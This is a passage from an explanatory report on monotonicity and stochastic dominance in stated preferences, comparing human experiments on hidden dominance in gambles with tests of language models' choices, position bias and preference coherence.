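# Monotonicity in stated preferences: testing whether language models respond to what an option contains or to how it is described

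## What it means to prefer more, and how the preference is tested

In the study of choice, monotonicity is the requirement that adding more of something a chooser values to an option, with everything else unchanged, never makes the chooser like that option less. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers use it to check whether people's answers about what they want mean what they seem to mean. Researchers now test language models in the same way to find out whether a model's choices depend on what an option contains or on how it is described.

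In one option, a clinic treats 200 patients a year free of charge. In another, the same clinic treats 300. Most people would choose the second. A chooser who picks the first might not care how many patients the clinic treats, or might care a good deal but suspect that a clinic with 300 patients hurries each of them. The chooser might also have skimmed the text and missed the number, or might habitually take whichever option comes first. Or the choice might be a slip, and the chooser would answer differently tomorrow. All of these lead to the same observed choice, and much of the work on monotonicity is an effort to distinguish them.

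### Attributes, dominance and description

An attribute is a property of an option that can vary in degree, such as price, lives saved, intensity of happiness or the number of patients a clinic treats. We can represent an option as a list of amounts, one per attribute, scored so that a higher number is better (for price, the score is the money saved). Option A dominates option B if A is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one: a_i ≥ b_i for every attribute i, and a_i > b_i for some i.

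Monotonicity concerns the simplest case of dominance. If A has more of one valued attribute than B and is otherwise identical, monotonicity requires V_A ≥ V_B, where V is the value the chooser puts on an option. The inequality is weak so that it permits indifference between the two clinics. A chooser who values treating patients violates it only by preferring the smaller clinic.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), called dominance "perhaps the most obvious principle of rational choice". They thought only invariance was as hard to give up. This principle, which this report calls description invariance, says that different representations of the same choice should yield the same preference. Their first illustration came from a study of treatments for lung cancer. One group of respondents read that of 100 people having surgery, 90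 live through the post-operative period; another group read that 10 die. The other statistics also gave both groups the same facts, in terms of survival for the first and death for the second. In the first group, 18% chose radiation therapy, compared with 44% in the second. A framing effect is a change in preference like this one, caused by a change in the description while the options stay the same.

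Monotonicity requires a preference to move in a certain direction when an option's content changes, while description invariance requires it to stay the same when only the wording changes. The two requirements are distinct in principle, but a text-based test of monotonicity always changes the wording along with the content, because offering a language model a larger clinic means writing a different sentence. A tester who sees the preference move, or fail to move, therefore has to work out which of the two changes was responsible.

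Most of these answers are stated preferences, meaning answers to a question about a choice that has no real consequence. For example, someone who says she would rather have the larger clinic pays nothing towards it.

### Choice with noise

Neither people nor models give the same answer every time. The usual way to allow for this is to suppose that the chooser puts a steady value on each option, and that a random disturbance joins that value at the moment of choice. With one common assumption about the shape of the disturbance, the result is the logit rule:

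P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

The economist Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a practical method in the early 1970s. He recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The probability of choosing an option depends only on the gap between the two values. If the larger clinic is worth 1 and the smaller clinic 0, the rule gives the larger clinic a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, of being chosen. A gap of 2 raises that to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%, while a gap of zero gives 50%. V is measured in units of noise, so a gap of 1 is about as large as the typical disturbance.

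With a gap of 1, a chooser who obeys this rule and prefers the larger clinic will still pick the smaller one 27% of the time, so one wrong answer is very weak evidence against that preference. The better measure is the win rate, the share of repeated trials in which the chooser picks an option over a given alternative. In ten independent trials, the smaller clinic has only about a 3% chance of winning more than half.

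By the same reasoning, monotonicity can only constrain which option a noisy chooser is more likely to pick. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) requires the dominating option to have the higher probability, however slight the lead. A model may give a dominated option a 40% chance and still pass. Under the logit rule, more noise moves a better option's win rate towards 50% but never past it, so noise alone cannot explain a long-run win rate of 35%.

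### Asking a language model

The standard method is the forced choice, a question that requires the respondent to name one of the options offered. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which much of the later work starts from, presented a model with two short descriptions labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and told it to reply with only the letter. The prompt did not allow "neither" or "it depends" as an answer.

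What happens next is mechanical enough to write down. A language model produces text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the system draws a token at random from them:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and τ is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. For just the two tokens "A" and "B", the formula reduces to the logit rule, with the difference in value equal to (u_A − u_B) / τ. If the logit of "A" is 1 higher than that of "B", the probability of "A" is 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring answer approaches 100%.

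Buchanan and Foster emphasize that the logit rule is a guess about a hidden process in human subjects, but describes the sampling step exactly for a model that must answer in one token. Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the logits measure how much the model values anything, since a score for the letter "A" could reflect the letter itself, its place on the page or the clinic it labels. They accept this, and treat conditions such as monotonicity as things to test.

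A researcher can estimate these probabilities by asking repeatedly and counting the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Another method is to read the scores directly. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) collected ratings from 0 to 5 and computed the whole distribution of answers from the scores of the six digits, so it did not need to repeat the same question many times.

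Reading the scores takes less computation and is more exact where it works, but some providers do not expose them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the first token may not be the answer, because a model may begin with a preliminary remark. Buchanan and Foster found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, put roughly a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the answer labels. First-token scores and written answers can also favor different options. In those cases, the written answer changes less when the options are reshuffled, according to earlier work reviewed in *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

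Reshuffling matters because models can favour an option for its place in the list or its label, whatever its content. These position effects vary enormously in size. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgement about persuasion, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of experiments in which models chose between texts, found a much wider range, with the first option chosen between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time across 27 runs. Two runs of the same comparison on the same day, with the same model, gave 11% and 49%. Researchers still dispute how much of this comes from the label and how much from the place. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy for models that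 return only text and that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface.

So testers ask in both orders. Suppose the larger clinic's content adds 1 to its logit, and the label A adds 2 to the logit of whichever option has it. When the larger clinic is A, the logit gap in its favour is 1 + 2 = 3, and the model chooses it 95% of the time. When it is B, the gap is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model chooses it only 27% of the time. A tester who used only the second order would report a failure of monotonicity caused entirely by the label.

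Two repairs are common. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, which here gives a win rate of 61%. Buchanan and Foster subtract one gap from the other and halve the result, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which recovers the content gap and the corresponding 73%. Both get the direction right, but pooling understates the strength of the preference. At temperature zero, pooling can erase the preference. If the model answers "A" both times, the win rate is 50% and the larger clinic appears to be worth no more than the smaller.

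Mazeika and colleagues read such cases as indifference. In their example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. They also show that pooling both orders makes a model's other choices easier to predict. These results are decent evidence that a model can show a position effect and still have preferences. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4o was strictly indifferent at $3,000, since a preference too small to overcome the pull of the label would produce the same answers. The distinction matters for a test of monotonicity because the differences being tested are often small.

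Choices between identical options show the label's effect most clearly. Buchanan and Foster offered each of twelve models a choice between two investment portfolios with the same return and the same risk. On an index where 1 means the model treats the two labels equally and 0 means it always chooses the same label, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. But when one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it once the researchers had removed the position effect.

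### From many choices to one scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and collected forced choices between pairs of them from 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so an algorithm picked pairs whose outcomes had seldom come up or seemed close in value, since these were likely to be the most informative.

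To these choices they fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of the logit rule with a bell-shaped disturbance. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability much as the logit rule does. The fitting procedure searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The test is then whether the fitted numbers predict choices that played no part in the fitting. If they do, the choices hang together as though they came from a single scale.

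They did, and more so in larger models. Larger models were also more decisive and less prone to cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, but in the largest models the rate fell below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from this that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and become more coherent with scale. They also used the fitted utilities to estimate, among other things, exchange rates between goods such as lives in different countries.

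The basic measurement has held up on newer systems. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven models and four kinds of outcome, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. In the same experiment, they found no sign that preferred outcomes motivated the models to do better work. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested graded versions of the same outcomes and found no steady rise in coherence with capability, which counts against the claim about scale.

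The two results are compatible because a ranking can be consistent without being monotone. The 500 outcomes include receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. A model that always ranked the $10 higher, and ranked everything else consistently with that, would have no cycles and a perfect fit. Transitivity requires comparisons to be consistent with one another but doesn't determine which option in any pair should rank higher.

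Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it correlated highly across changes of language, spelling, label and question wording. But when the outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid strike, the correlation can stay high even if closely ranked outcomes swap places, which are the ones a test of monotonicity compares. Ajayi and colleagues designed their test to address this gap. They reason that a model that prefers A to B should, outside unusual cases, also prefer an improved A to B.

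### What a failed test establishes

Suppose a chooser prefers a clinic with 200 patients to one with 300. A tester needs four premises to conclude that the chooser is responding to how the options are presented and not to what they contain.

1. The chooser values the attribute, and still values more of it at the amounts in question.
2. Nothing else that matters to the chooser changed along with it.
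3. The chooser registered the difference between the options.
4. The failure is larger than random error would produce.

Any of them can be false. The first is a claim about the chooser's values and doesn't follow from logic alone. Buchanan and Foster point out that a perfectly rational investor with a taste for risk may prefer the riskier portfolio, so their dominance test assumes a chooser who dislikes risk. Many goods also stop being good at some amount. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes about books, films and games because further hours of play add less and less value.

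The second premise fails when the extra amount also changes something else the chooser cares about, as with the chooser who takes 300 patients to mean rushed appointments. That chooser has a coherent preference about quality of care, and the tester has mislabelled it. Ajayi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a separate model check each improved version for unintended changes, and they discarded 46 of their 146 sets of outcomes after the audit. The model under test may still read more into the sentences than the auditor did, so it helps that they also had each tested model compare the versions directly.

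Direct comparison also bears on the third premise. A respondent who didn't notice the number of patients treated has revealed nothing about how they value treating patients. The tester can ask a person afterwards which clinic treated more, and can ask a model the same question in a fresh conversation. However, a correct answer from the model shows only that it can identify the difference when asked, not that the difference affected its original choice.

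A random error rate of 3 in 100, the figure given earlier, is low for a single comparison, but over a thousand comparisons it would produce about thirty spurious failures from a chooser with perfectly orderly values. Setting the temperature to zero, as Ajayi and colleagues did for their twenty trials per pair, removes sampling noise. It doesn't remove accidents of phrasing, which raise the score in one sentence and lower it in the next, and repeating the same sentence won't average them away. Tversky and Kahneman judged the departures they saw in people "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". The lung cancer figures are the sort of evidence that supports such a judgment, because they shifted by 26 percentage points in a predictable direction across hundreds of respondents.

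A failure therefore has several possible causes, and not all of them reflect badly on the chooser. If the first or second premise is false, the chooser may have a real value that the tester did not foresee. If the third is false, the cause is a problem with reading or attention. If the fourth is false, there may be nothing to explain. The presentation of the options is the likely cause only when all four premises hold.

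Passing the test does not prove that a model prefers more, either. A model that always picks the larger number, whatever the number counts, will choose a clinic that treats 300 patients over one that treats 200. If the options are instead a clinic that turns away 300 people and one that turns away 200, the same habit leads it to choose the worse one. A test cannot distinguish this kind of habit from a preference for more if the better option always has the larger number.

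## Choosing a worse gamble: obvious and hidden dominance

There may be a good reason to prefer a smaller clinic, but in a gamble for money it is hard to think of one for preferring a smaller chance of the same prize. Someone who picks the worse of two gambles has most likely made a mistake, and an experimenter can vary how the gambles look on the page to find out what caused it.

Dominance needs restating for options that involve chance. Gamble A has first-order stochastic dominance over gamble B if, for every amount, A gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount a higher chance:

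P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every amount x, with > for at least one x

We can picture each gamble as an urn of 100 tickets with prizes printed on them, and lay the tickets from each urn in a row from the lowest prize to the highest, with the two rows side by side. A dominates B if every ticket in A's row is worth at least as much as the ticket beside it in B's row, and at least one is worth more. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose A, whether they are cautious or reckless.

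Sometimes it is easy to see that one gamble is better than another. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, use the term "transparent dominance" for pairs of gambles that are identical except that one pays more for the same event or gives a higher chance of the better prize. For example, a 90% chance of $96 with $12 otherwise transparently dominates an 85% chance of $96 with $12 otherwise.

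People also do fairly well when it takes a little work to see that one option is worse. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, analysed the choices of 140 students in several standard tasks for measuring attitudes to risk. In one task, a student spends a budget on two securities, each of which pays out in only one of two possible states. Suppose the states are equally likely and the securities cost 0.4 and 0.6 a unit. Buying 7.5 units of the cheaper security and 15 of the more expensive one costs 12. Buying 15 of the cheaper and 7.5 of the more expensive gives the same chances of the same payoffs for 10.5, so nobody should hold more of the expensive security. Students broke this rule in 263 of 1,960 trials, whereas random choice would have produced about 761 violations. Across all the tasks, the violation rate was roughly 10%, and only about 1% of choices were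 serious violations. Most of the other violations were near misses, such as a click a few dozen pixels from an acceptable point on the screen.

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1986 that the format can make people much more likely to choose a dominated gamble. They described gambles as urns of coloured marbles, in which the colour drawn decides the prize, and wrote the same choice in two ways. In the transparent version, both urns held the same number of marbles of each colour, and the better gamble paid at least as much for every colour. In the masked version, the numbers no longer matched, and the better gamble paid the same or less for each colour. Of the 124 people who saw the masked version, 58% chose the dominated gamble, a higher share than among the 88 who saw the transparent one.

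The psychologist Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, points out two weaknesses in this result. With 124 people, 58% is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so the masked version may have confused some of them into guessing. The two versions also differed in more than colour, because the masked one combined outcomes that the transparent one listed separately. Tversky and Kahneman thought the colours were responsible, but Birnbaum suspected the combining of outcomes and had a way to test it.

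### A recipe for hiding dominance

The recipe starts from an ordinary gamble with a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Each line in such a description, a probability paired with a prize, is a branch. To make a better gamble, split the 10% branch into two branches of 5% and raise one of them from $12 to $14. To make a worse gamble, go back to the start, split the 90% branch into 85% and 5%, and lower the 5% prize from $96 to $90. The results are:

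- Better gamble: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
- Worse gamble: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

One gamble is worse by the definition of stochastic dominance, but it looks attractive at first because it has two large prizes and only one small one.

| Chance of winning at least | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
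| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

The better gamble pays more in two rows and the same in the other two. Its average payout is only slightly higher, at $87.70 against $87.30, but it is better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk.

Birnbaum and Navarrete gave 100 undergraduates this pair and three others like it. The students chose the dominated gamble about 70% of the time, which is too often to be explained by guessing. Birnbaum had published the recipe and its prediction in 1997, before anyone had tested it, so the result is unlikely to be a lucky find among many gambles.

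A second round of splitting makes the error mostly disappear. Write the better gamble's 90% branch as 85% and 5%, and the worse gamble's 10% branch as 5% and 5%. Neither gamble has changed, but their branches now match:

| Chance | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

In the split form, a reader only has to compare the gambles row by row. Among 172 people who saw the gambles as plain text in Birnbaum's study, 63% chose the worse gamble in the original form and 13% chose it in the split form. Each person answered both questions as part of a set of 20 choices.

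### Why splitting a branch changes the choice

Birnbaum and Navarrete prove that anyone who satisfies three conditions must choose the better gamble. The first is transitivity. The second is outcome monotonicity, which means that raising one prize and leaving the rest of the gamble alone makes the gamble better. The third is coalescing, which means that merging two branches with the same prize, by adding their probabilities, doesn't change the gamble's value.

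The proof follows the steps of the recipe. The better gamble beats a gamble with branches of 90% for $96, 5% for $12 and 5% for $12, because it pays $14 instead of $12 on one 5% branch. By coalescing, that gamble is worth the same as the starting gamble, and so is a gamble with branches of 85% for $96, 5% for $96 and 10% for $12. This last gamble beats the worse gamble, because it pays $96 instead of $90 on one 5% branch. By transitivity, the better gamble beats the worse one.

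Someone who chooses the worse gamble must therefore violate at least one of the three conditions. Most people choose correctly when the gambles are split, so they do prefer $96 to $90 and $14 to $12 when they can see the comparison. This is evidence for outcome monotonicity in direct choice, although Birnbaum notes that people who judge gambles one at a time sometimes violate it. People who choose the worse gamble are probably violating coalescing, which is a narrow case of description invariance because the merged and split forms describe the same gamble.

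The most direct test is to ask people to choose between a gamble and the same gamble with one outcome split into two entries. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, gave this choice to 401 people, who could also say they were indifferent. The gambles differed only in that one listed a 90% chance of $96 and the other listed an 85% chance of $96 and a 5% chance of $96. Before any training, 214 people preferred the split version, 55 preferred the merged one and 132 were indifferent. Random error would have divided the 269 who stated a preference about evenly.

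Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 and which many economists use to describe risky choice, cannot produce either result. The theory lets people distort probabilities, but the distortion applies to the chance of winning an amount or more. With prizes ordered from best to worst, the value of a gamble with no losses is

V = Σ u(x_i) · [W(P_i) − W(P_{i−1})]

where u(x_i) is the subjective value of prize x_i, P_i is the chance of winning x_i or more, and W is a weighting function that rises from 0 to 1. If two branches have the same prize, their weights add up to the weight of the merged branch. Birnbaum gives the example of a 20% chance of $100 split into 10% and 10%. With Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates, the two pieces get weights of 0.186 and 0.075, and the merged branch gets 0.261.

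Rearranging the formula for the $96 pair shows why the theory must favour the better gamble. Its lead over the worse gamble is

[W(0.95) − W(0.90)] · [u(14) − u(12)] + [W(0.90) − W(0.85)] · [u(96) − u(90)]

Both terms are positive for any W that rises with probability and any u that rises with money, so no choice of parameters would make the theory predict a preference for the worse gamble. With the 1992 estimates, the better gamble is worth 42.2 and the worse one 41.9, whether merged or split.

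The transfer of attention exchange model, or TAX, assigns weights to the branches themselves. Each branch begins with a weight t(p) = p^0.7, which gives small probabilities more than their share. It then passes a fraction 1/(n + 1) of that weight to every branch with a lower prize, where n is the number of branches. Birnbaum and Navarrete compare this to taxing wealth and redistributing it. With the branches again ordered from best to worst, the final weights and the value are

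w_i = t(p_i) − (n − i) · t(p_i) / (n + 1) + Σ_{j<i} t(p_j) / (n + 1)

V = Σ w_i · x_i / Σ t(p_i)

In the better gamble, the starting weights are 0.929 for $96 and 0.123 each for $14 and $12. With three branches, a quarter of each branch's starting weight moves to each lower branch. The $96 branch therefore loses 0.232 to each of the other two and ends with 0.464. The $14 branch gains 0.232, loses 0.031 to the $12 branch and ends with 0.324. The $12 branch ends with 0.386. Dividing each final weight by the total gives the shares below, and the same steps give the shares for the worse gamble.

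| Branch | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prize | $96, weight 39.5% | $96, weight 36.7% |
| Middle prize | $14, weight 27.6% | $90, weight 25.9% |
| Lowest prize | $12, weight 32.8% | $12, weight 37.3% |
| TAX value | $45.8 | $63.1 |

The middle branch causes the violation. It has a 5% probability but more than a quarter of the weight, and it pays $14 in the better gamble and $90 in the worse one. In the split form, both gambles have branches with the same probabilities and therefore the same weights (28.3%, 20.0%, 23.9% and 27.8%). The better gamble pays at least as much on every branch, so its value must be higher, at $53.1 against $51.4. These numbers also imply that splitting the better gamble's top branch raises its value from $45.8 to $53.1. Most people likewise tended to favor the split version when they compared a gamble with its own split version.

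The parameters in this calculation came from earlier data on other choices, so they were not fitted to this result. Still, the evidence against coalescing is stronger than the evidence for TAX in particular. A related model that multiplies weights instead of transferring them makes the same predictions in these studies, and people who simply counted the large prizes would also choose the worse gamble. TAX adds an explanation of why the error is uncommon elsewhere. When Birnbaum generated random pairs of three-branch gambles, one gamble dominated the other in a third of the pairs, but TAX predicted a wrong choice in fewer than 2 pairs in 10,000.

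### Twelve ways of showing the same gambles

Decimal probabilities could be the problem. Some psychologists have argued that people reason better with counts, such as 5 tickets in 100, and others suggested to Birnbaum that a picture would let people see the branches add up. The 2004 paper reports four studies in which 3,440 participants made choices across 12 conditions. Three people in each study won the chance to play one of their chosen gambles, with prizes of up to $110, so the choices had a small real consequence.

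Averaged over the 12 conditions and two pairs of gambles, people chose the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time in the merged form and 12.2% of the time in the split form. Here are the results for the $96 pair in six of the conditions:

| How people saw the gambles | Wrong choices, merged | Wrong choices, split |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in text | 63% | 13% |
| Pie charts | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets out of 100 | 71% | 6% |
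| List of all 20 equally likely prizes | 61% | 9% |
| The same list, at most ten prizes to a line | 56% | 13% |
| Chance of winning each prize or more | 80% | 18% |

The errors with the list of 20 prizes are the most surprising. Crossing out the prizes common to both gambles leaves $96 and $14 in one and $90 and $12 in the other, which can be compared without arithmetic. Yet 61% still chose the worse gamble when each distinct prize had its own line. Limiting the lines to ten prizes split the long row of $96 tickets in two, and the error rate across both pairs fell to 53%, the lowest of the new conditions. TAX had predicted a reduction without a reversal, because the worse gamble's lead shrinks from 17.3 to 4.5 if each line counts as a branch.

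The format in the last row of the table states the numbers that define stochastic dominance, so people could have compared the gambles line by line. Yet across the two pairs, 83% of choices were wrong, compared with 62% in a control group that saw ordinary text. One possible reason is that people read "a 90% chance of $90 or more" as a branch worth $90 and compared it with "a 95% chance of $14 or more".

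Birnbaum also separated the two changes that Tversky and Kahneman had made together. In a study of 157 students, the gambles used marbles whose colours either matched across the two urns or did not. In the merged form, 74.6% chose the dominated gamble when the colours matched and 74.1% when they did not. In the split form, the figures were 14.6% and 16.6%. The colours hardly mattered, and the splitting accounted for nearly all of the difference. The format probably did have the effect Tversky and Kahneman described, but they probably misidentified which part of it was responsible.

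### Can people learn to see it?

The 2025 study began in a Newcastle pub in 2010, when its authors disagreed about whether it would be easy to get people to notice the dominance. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues therefore designed training that showed people exactly how a merged gamble splits.

In the first experiment, 1,309 online participants chose between lotteries with 20 or 25 tickets. Two groups chose, went through the training and chose again. The training screen showed the two gambles one above the other, with their branches aligned. As participants switched between the merged and split views, vertical lines appeared and faded to mark where the branches divided. They had to switch at least six times, and the instructions told them to compare the gambles ticket by ticket. A third group received no training and saw only the split form.

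After planned exclusions, 1,072 people remained. Before training, 68% of the group that saw the $96 pair chose the worse gamble, compared with 18% of the group that saw its split form. After training on that pair, the error rate was still 55%. The other trained group practised on a different pair, on which 71% had chosen the worse gamble. After this training, 63% of the group's choices on the $96 pair were wrong. Across both trained groups, the error rate fell by 11 percentage points.

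The training screen did help while people were looking at it. In the group that trained on the $96 pair, 81 of 343 people chose the worse gamble before training, the better one during it, and the worse one again as soon as it ended. These people seem to have recognized the dominance on the training screen without applying the method to the next screen.

A second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several explanations for the small improvement. In a control group that waited 20 seconds instead of being trained, the error rate rose slightly, from 65.4% to 66.2%. In the comparable trained group, it fell from 69.7% to 59.2%. The training therefore reduced the error rate by about 11 percentage points, an effect that practice alone doesn't explain.

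Of the 398 people who had the training before making any choice, 56% still chose the dominated gamble, so they weren't sticking to an earlier answer to seem consistent. Forcing people to choose doesn't create the error either. When 401 people could say they were indifferent, only 17 did so before training, and 74% chose the worse gamble.

The most informative question was which gamble was more likely to give a better outcome. People who knowingly preferred the worse gamble would have named the better one, but hardly any did. Their preferences followed mistaken beliefs about which gamble was better. Of the 395 people who answered both questions, 196 preferred the worse gamble and judged it more likely to give a better outcome, both before and after training. Another 86 made both errors before training and corrected both afterwards.

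That leaves random error, which repeated questions can measure. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the worse gamble, and everybody presses the wrong button with probability e, independently each time. Then

P(worse gamble chosen twice) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

and the share who contradict themselves across two identical questions is 2e(1 − e). In the control group, 95 of 402 people contradicted themselves, which gives an error rate of about 14%. With that rate, the model estimates that 72% truly preferred the worse gamble, compared with 63% after training. Allowing for slips thus makes the problem look slightly larger than the raw figures suggest.

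The first of the four premises of a monotonicity test is safe here, because these people wanted the gamble that would pay more. The third fails, because the arrangement of the branches kept them from registering which gamble was better, even though they saw every number. An experimenter who had used only the merged form might have wrongly concluded that they did not care about the chance of a large prize. Not everyone makes this error. In earlier work that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite, the error rate was about 70% among high school graduates, 60% among people with bachelor's degrees and 50% among those with PhDs, and it was 42% among PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making.

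### Visible dominance in language models

Buchanan and Foster offered portfolios to twelve language models from six developers, none of which reasoned before answering. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. Expected returns ran from 2% to 18% in steps of one point and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five, which makes 170 portfolios.

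The choices fed six measures, each with a maximum of 1. The table gives the range across the twelve models.

| Measure | What it checks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for all |
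| Transitivity | Three pairwise choices fit a single ranking | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes into another | 1.000 for all |
| Independence | A dominated third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, scored perfectly on monotonicity, never ranking a dominated portfolio above the one that dominated it. That result is striking compared with its scores on independence and on reflexivity, where it got 0.000.

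Independence failed in a subtler way. The experimenters added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so nobody who dislikes risk should want it. The score for each comparison is 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the resulting change in the log odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's average of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. Buchanan and Foster find that the order of preference stays fairly stable but its strength does not, which matters for any method that infers preference strength from choice probabilities.

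The monotonicity score depends on the correction for position effects described earlier, which works only if the effect is the same in both orders of a given pair. The correction still works if the effect varies between pairs, as it did here. For Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model, the average position effect was 0.30 in favour of the first option in one sample of pairs and 0.99 in favour of the second option in randomly drawn samples.

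For the seven open models, the correction did not turn failures into passes. In 1,260 pairs where one portfolio dominated the other, no model chose the same position in both orders. Position decided 14% of pairs when the choice required trading return against risk, and 42% when the experimenters matched the two portfolios for estimated value. So a position effect can be large in the logits without changing the choice, if the difference in content is large enough to outweigh it.

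Position bias between identical portfolios has no economic consequence, as Buchanan and Foster argue, because the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. But the 42% figure shows that the bias also decides many choices between different portfolios. The prompt's wording can also change the bias. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.088 on reflexivity with the standard prompt and 0.725 with a more compact one. On the easy choices that test monotonicity, by contrast, all seven open models scored 1.000 under three different wordings.

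### What the perfect score leaves open

Models with the same score can differ a great deal, because any lead for the better portfolio counts as a pass. Estimates in the same study show the size of these differences. Buchanan and Foster describe a portfolio's value as V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the degree of risk aversion. A scale factor κ converts a difference in V into a difference in logits.

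One portfolio has a 12% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 5% return and a standard deviation of 20%. The estimates imply a logit gap of about 11.6 for Gemma 4 31B, so it would practically always choose the better portfolio. For Llama 3.1 8B, the implied gap is about 0.33, so it would choose the better portfolio only 58% of the time. Both models still score 1.000. Anyone who relied on single answers from Llama 3.1 8B to pick investments would get the worse portfolio about four times in ten.

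The other limit is that a higher return with a lower standard deviation is not the same as stochastic dominance, although the paper at one point describes its result in those words. If the returns of the two portfolios just described follow bell curves, the 12% portfolio has about a 0.3% chance of returning 40% or more, and the 5% portfolio has about a 4% chance. An investor who needs a 40% return and cares about nothing else should choose the "dominated" portfolio. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross, so neither portfolio can stochastically dominate the other.

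A perfect score therefore partly reflects the models' values. All twelve favour higher returns, and all twelve showed a dislike of risk in the separate choices that required a trade-off. The perfect scores alone would not show that the models took risk into account, because the dominating portfolio always had the higher return and a model that ignored risk altogether would still have chosen it.

The better portfolio was also easy to spot, because each portfolio had only two numbers and the better one was ahead on both. The models should therefore be compared with people choosing between split gambles, who chose the worse gamble about 12% of the time, rather than between merged ones, where the rate was 64%. The models did better than people on this easy kind of problem, but that is weak evidence of how they would do on the hard kind.

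Models that reason before answering may behave differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason with models that don't on tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, but not stochastic dominance. The reasoning models satisfied the tested conditions more often. When Qwen3 4B reasoned first, it nearly always chose between a gamble and a sure sum according to the average payout. A model that did the same with the $96 pair would calculate averages of $87.70 and $87.30 and choose correctly, however the branches were presented. But reasoning does not always make models less sensitive to presentation. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain themselves before choosing, the average position effect grew in size in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B.

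A fair test of hidden dominance in models needs new gambles. The $96 pair has appeared in published papers since the 1990s, usually next to an explanation of the right answer, and a model could have learned that answer from its training text. The recipe makes new pairs easy to produce. Start, for instance, with an 88% chance of $83 and a 12% chance of $17:

- Better gamble: 88% chance of $83, 6% chance of $19, 6% chance of $17
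- Worse gamble: 82% chance of $83, 6% chance of $78, 12% chance of $17

TAX gives the better gamble a value of $42.8 and the worse one $56.1, so this pair should mislead people about as much as the original. The tester would show a model the merged and split forms, each in both orders and with many different amounts. A model that calculates average payouts should choose the better gamble in all four versions. A model that weights branches as people seem to should choose the worse gamble in the merged form and the better one in the split form. A model with a strong attachment to one label would choose a different gamble whenever the order changes, in both forms.

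## Sensitivity to amount when options are judged alone or together

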